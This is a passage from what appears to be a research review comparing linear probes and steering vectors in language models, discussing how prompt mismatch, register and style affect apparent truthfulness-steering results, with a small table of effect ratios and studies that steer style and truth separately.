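| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, so the mismatch between the texts had caused much of it. The gap between the best probe and the best steering vector remained in all six combinations of model and concept.

Sadeghi and Becker matched the probe and the steering vector by using the same text for both. For truthfulness in Gemma, this meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the effect of the difference of means by two thirds. An intermediate direction then looked 1.87 times as strong as the difference of means, mainly because the latter had become weaker. Removing a few words from the prompt therefore changed which vector seemed best. They did not rewrite any text in another style, so the comparison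 is not direct evidence about register.

### What a steering success can show

If a vector derived from textbook sentences made a model's casual replies more accurate, and the replies still sounded casual, this would show that the later layers respond to the vector in both registers, which no probe can show. The result would also be enough for someone who only wants accurate casual replies.

If steering changed the content of an output but not its style, that would not show that the vector contains only content. The vector could include a register component that is too weak to change the wording, or that later layers ignore in this kind of prompt. Stronger steering or a different prompt might then reveal it, as the bracket appeared when the vector came from multiple choice. The result also would not show that the model normally uses this direction. The concept vectors for "opposite" changed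 answers when the researchers amplified them, even though their heads had no clear effect in the patching test.

Failures are also ambiguous, because a style vector can be exactly perpendicular to a truth direction and still make answers less truthful. Later layers may combine the two signals, or strong steering may disrupt the model in general. StyliTruth made its style and truth directions perpendicular within each shared head, but the share of good answers was still 18 points below what appears to be the unsteered level.

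Separate control requires that the content vector not change style and that the style vector not change content. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied the strengths of their style and truth directions independently. Moderately increasing style strength generally improved the style score at any truth strength. Increasing truth strength produced more good answers when style steering was strong, but made little difference without style steering.

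They also tried the two steps in sequence, first restating an answer in the novel's style and then steering a second pass towards truth. The style score fell from 0.123 to 0.016, while the share of truthful and informative answers rose only from 33 to 35 percent. The truth vectors may have carried the plain style of the answers they came from, or the model may have returned to its usual style once the style steering stopped. Repeating the second pass without steering would distinguish these explanations.
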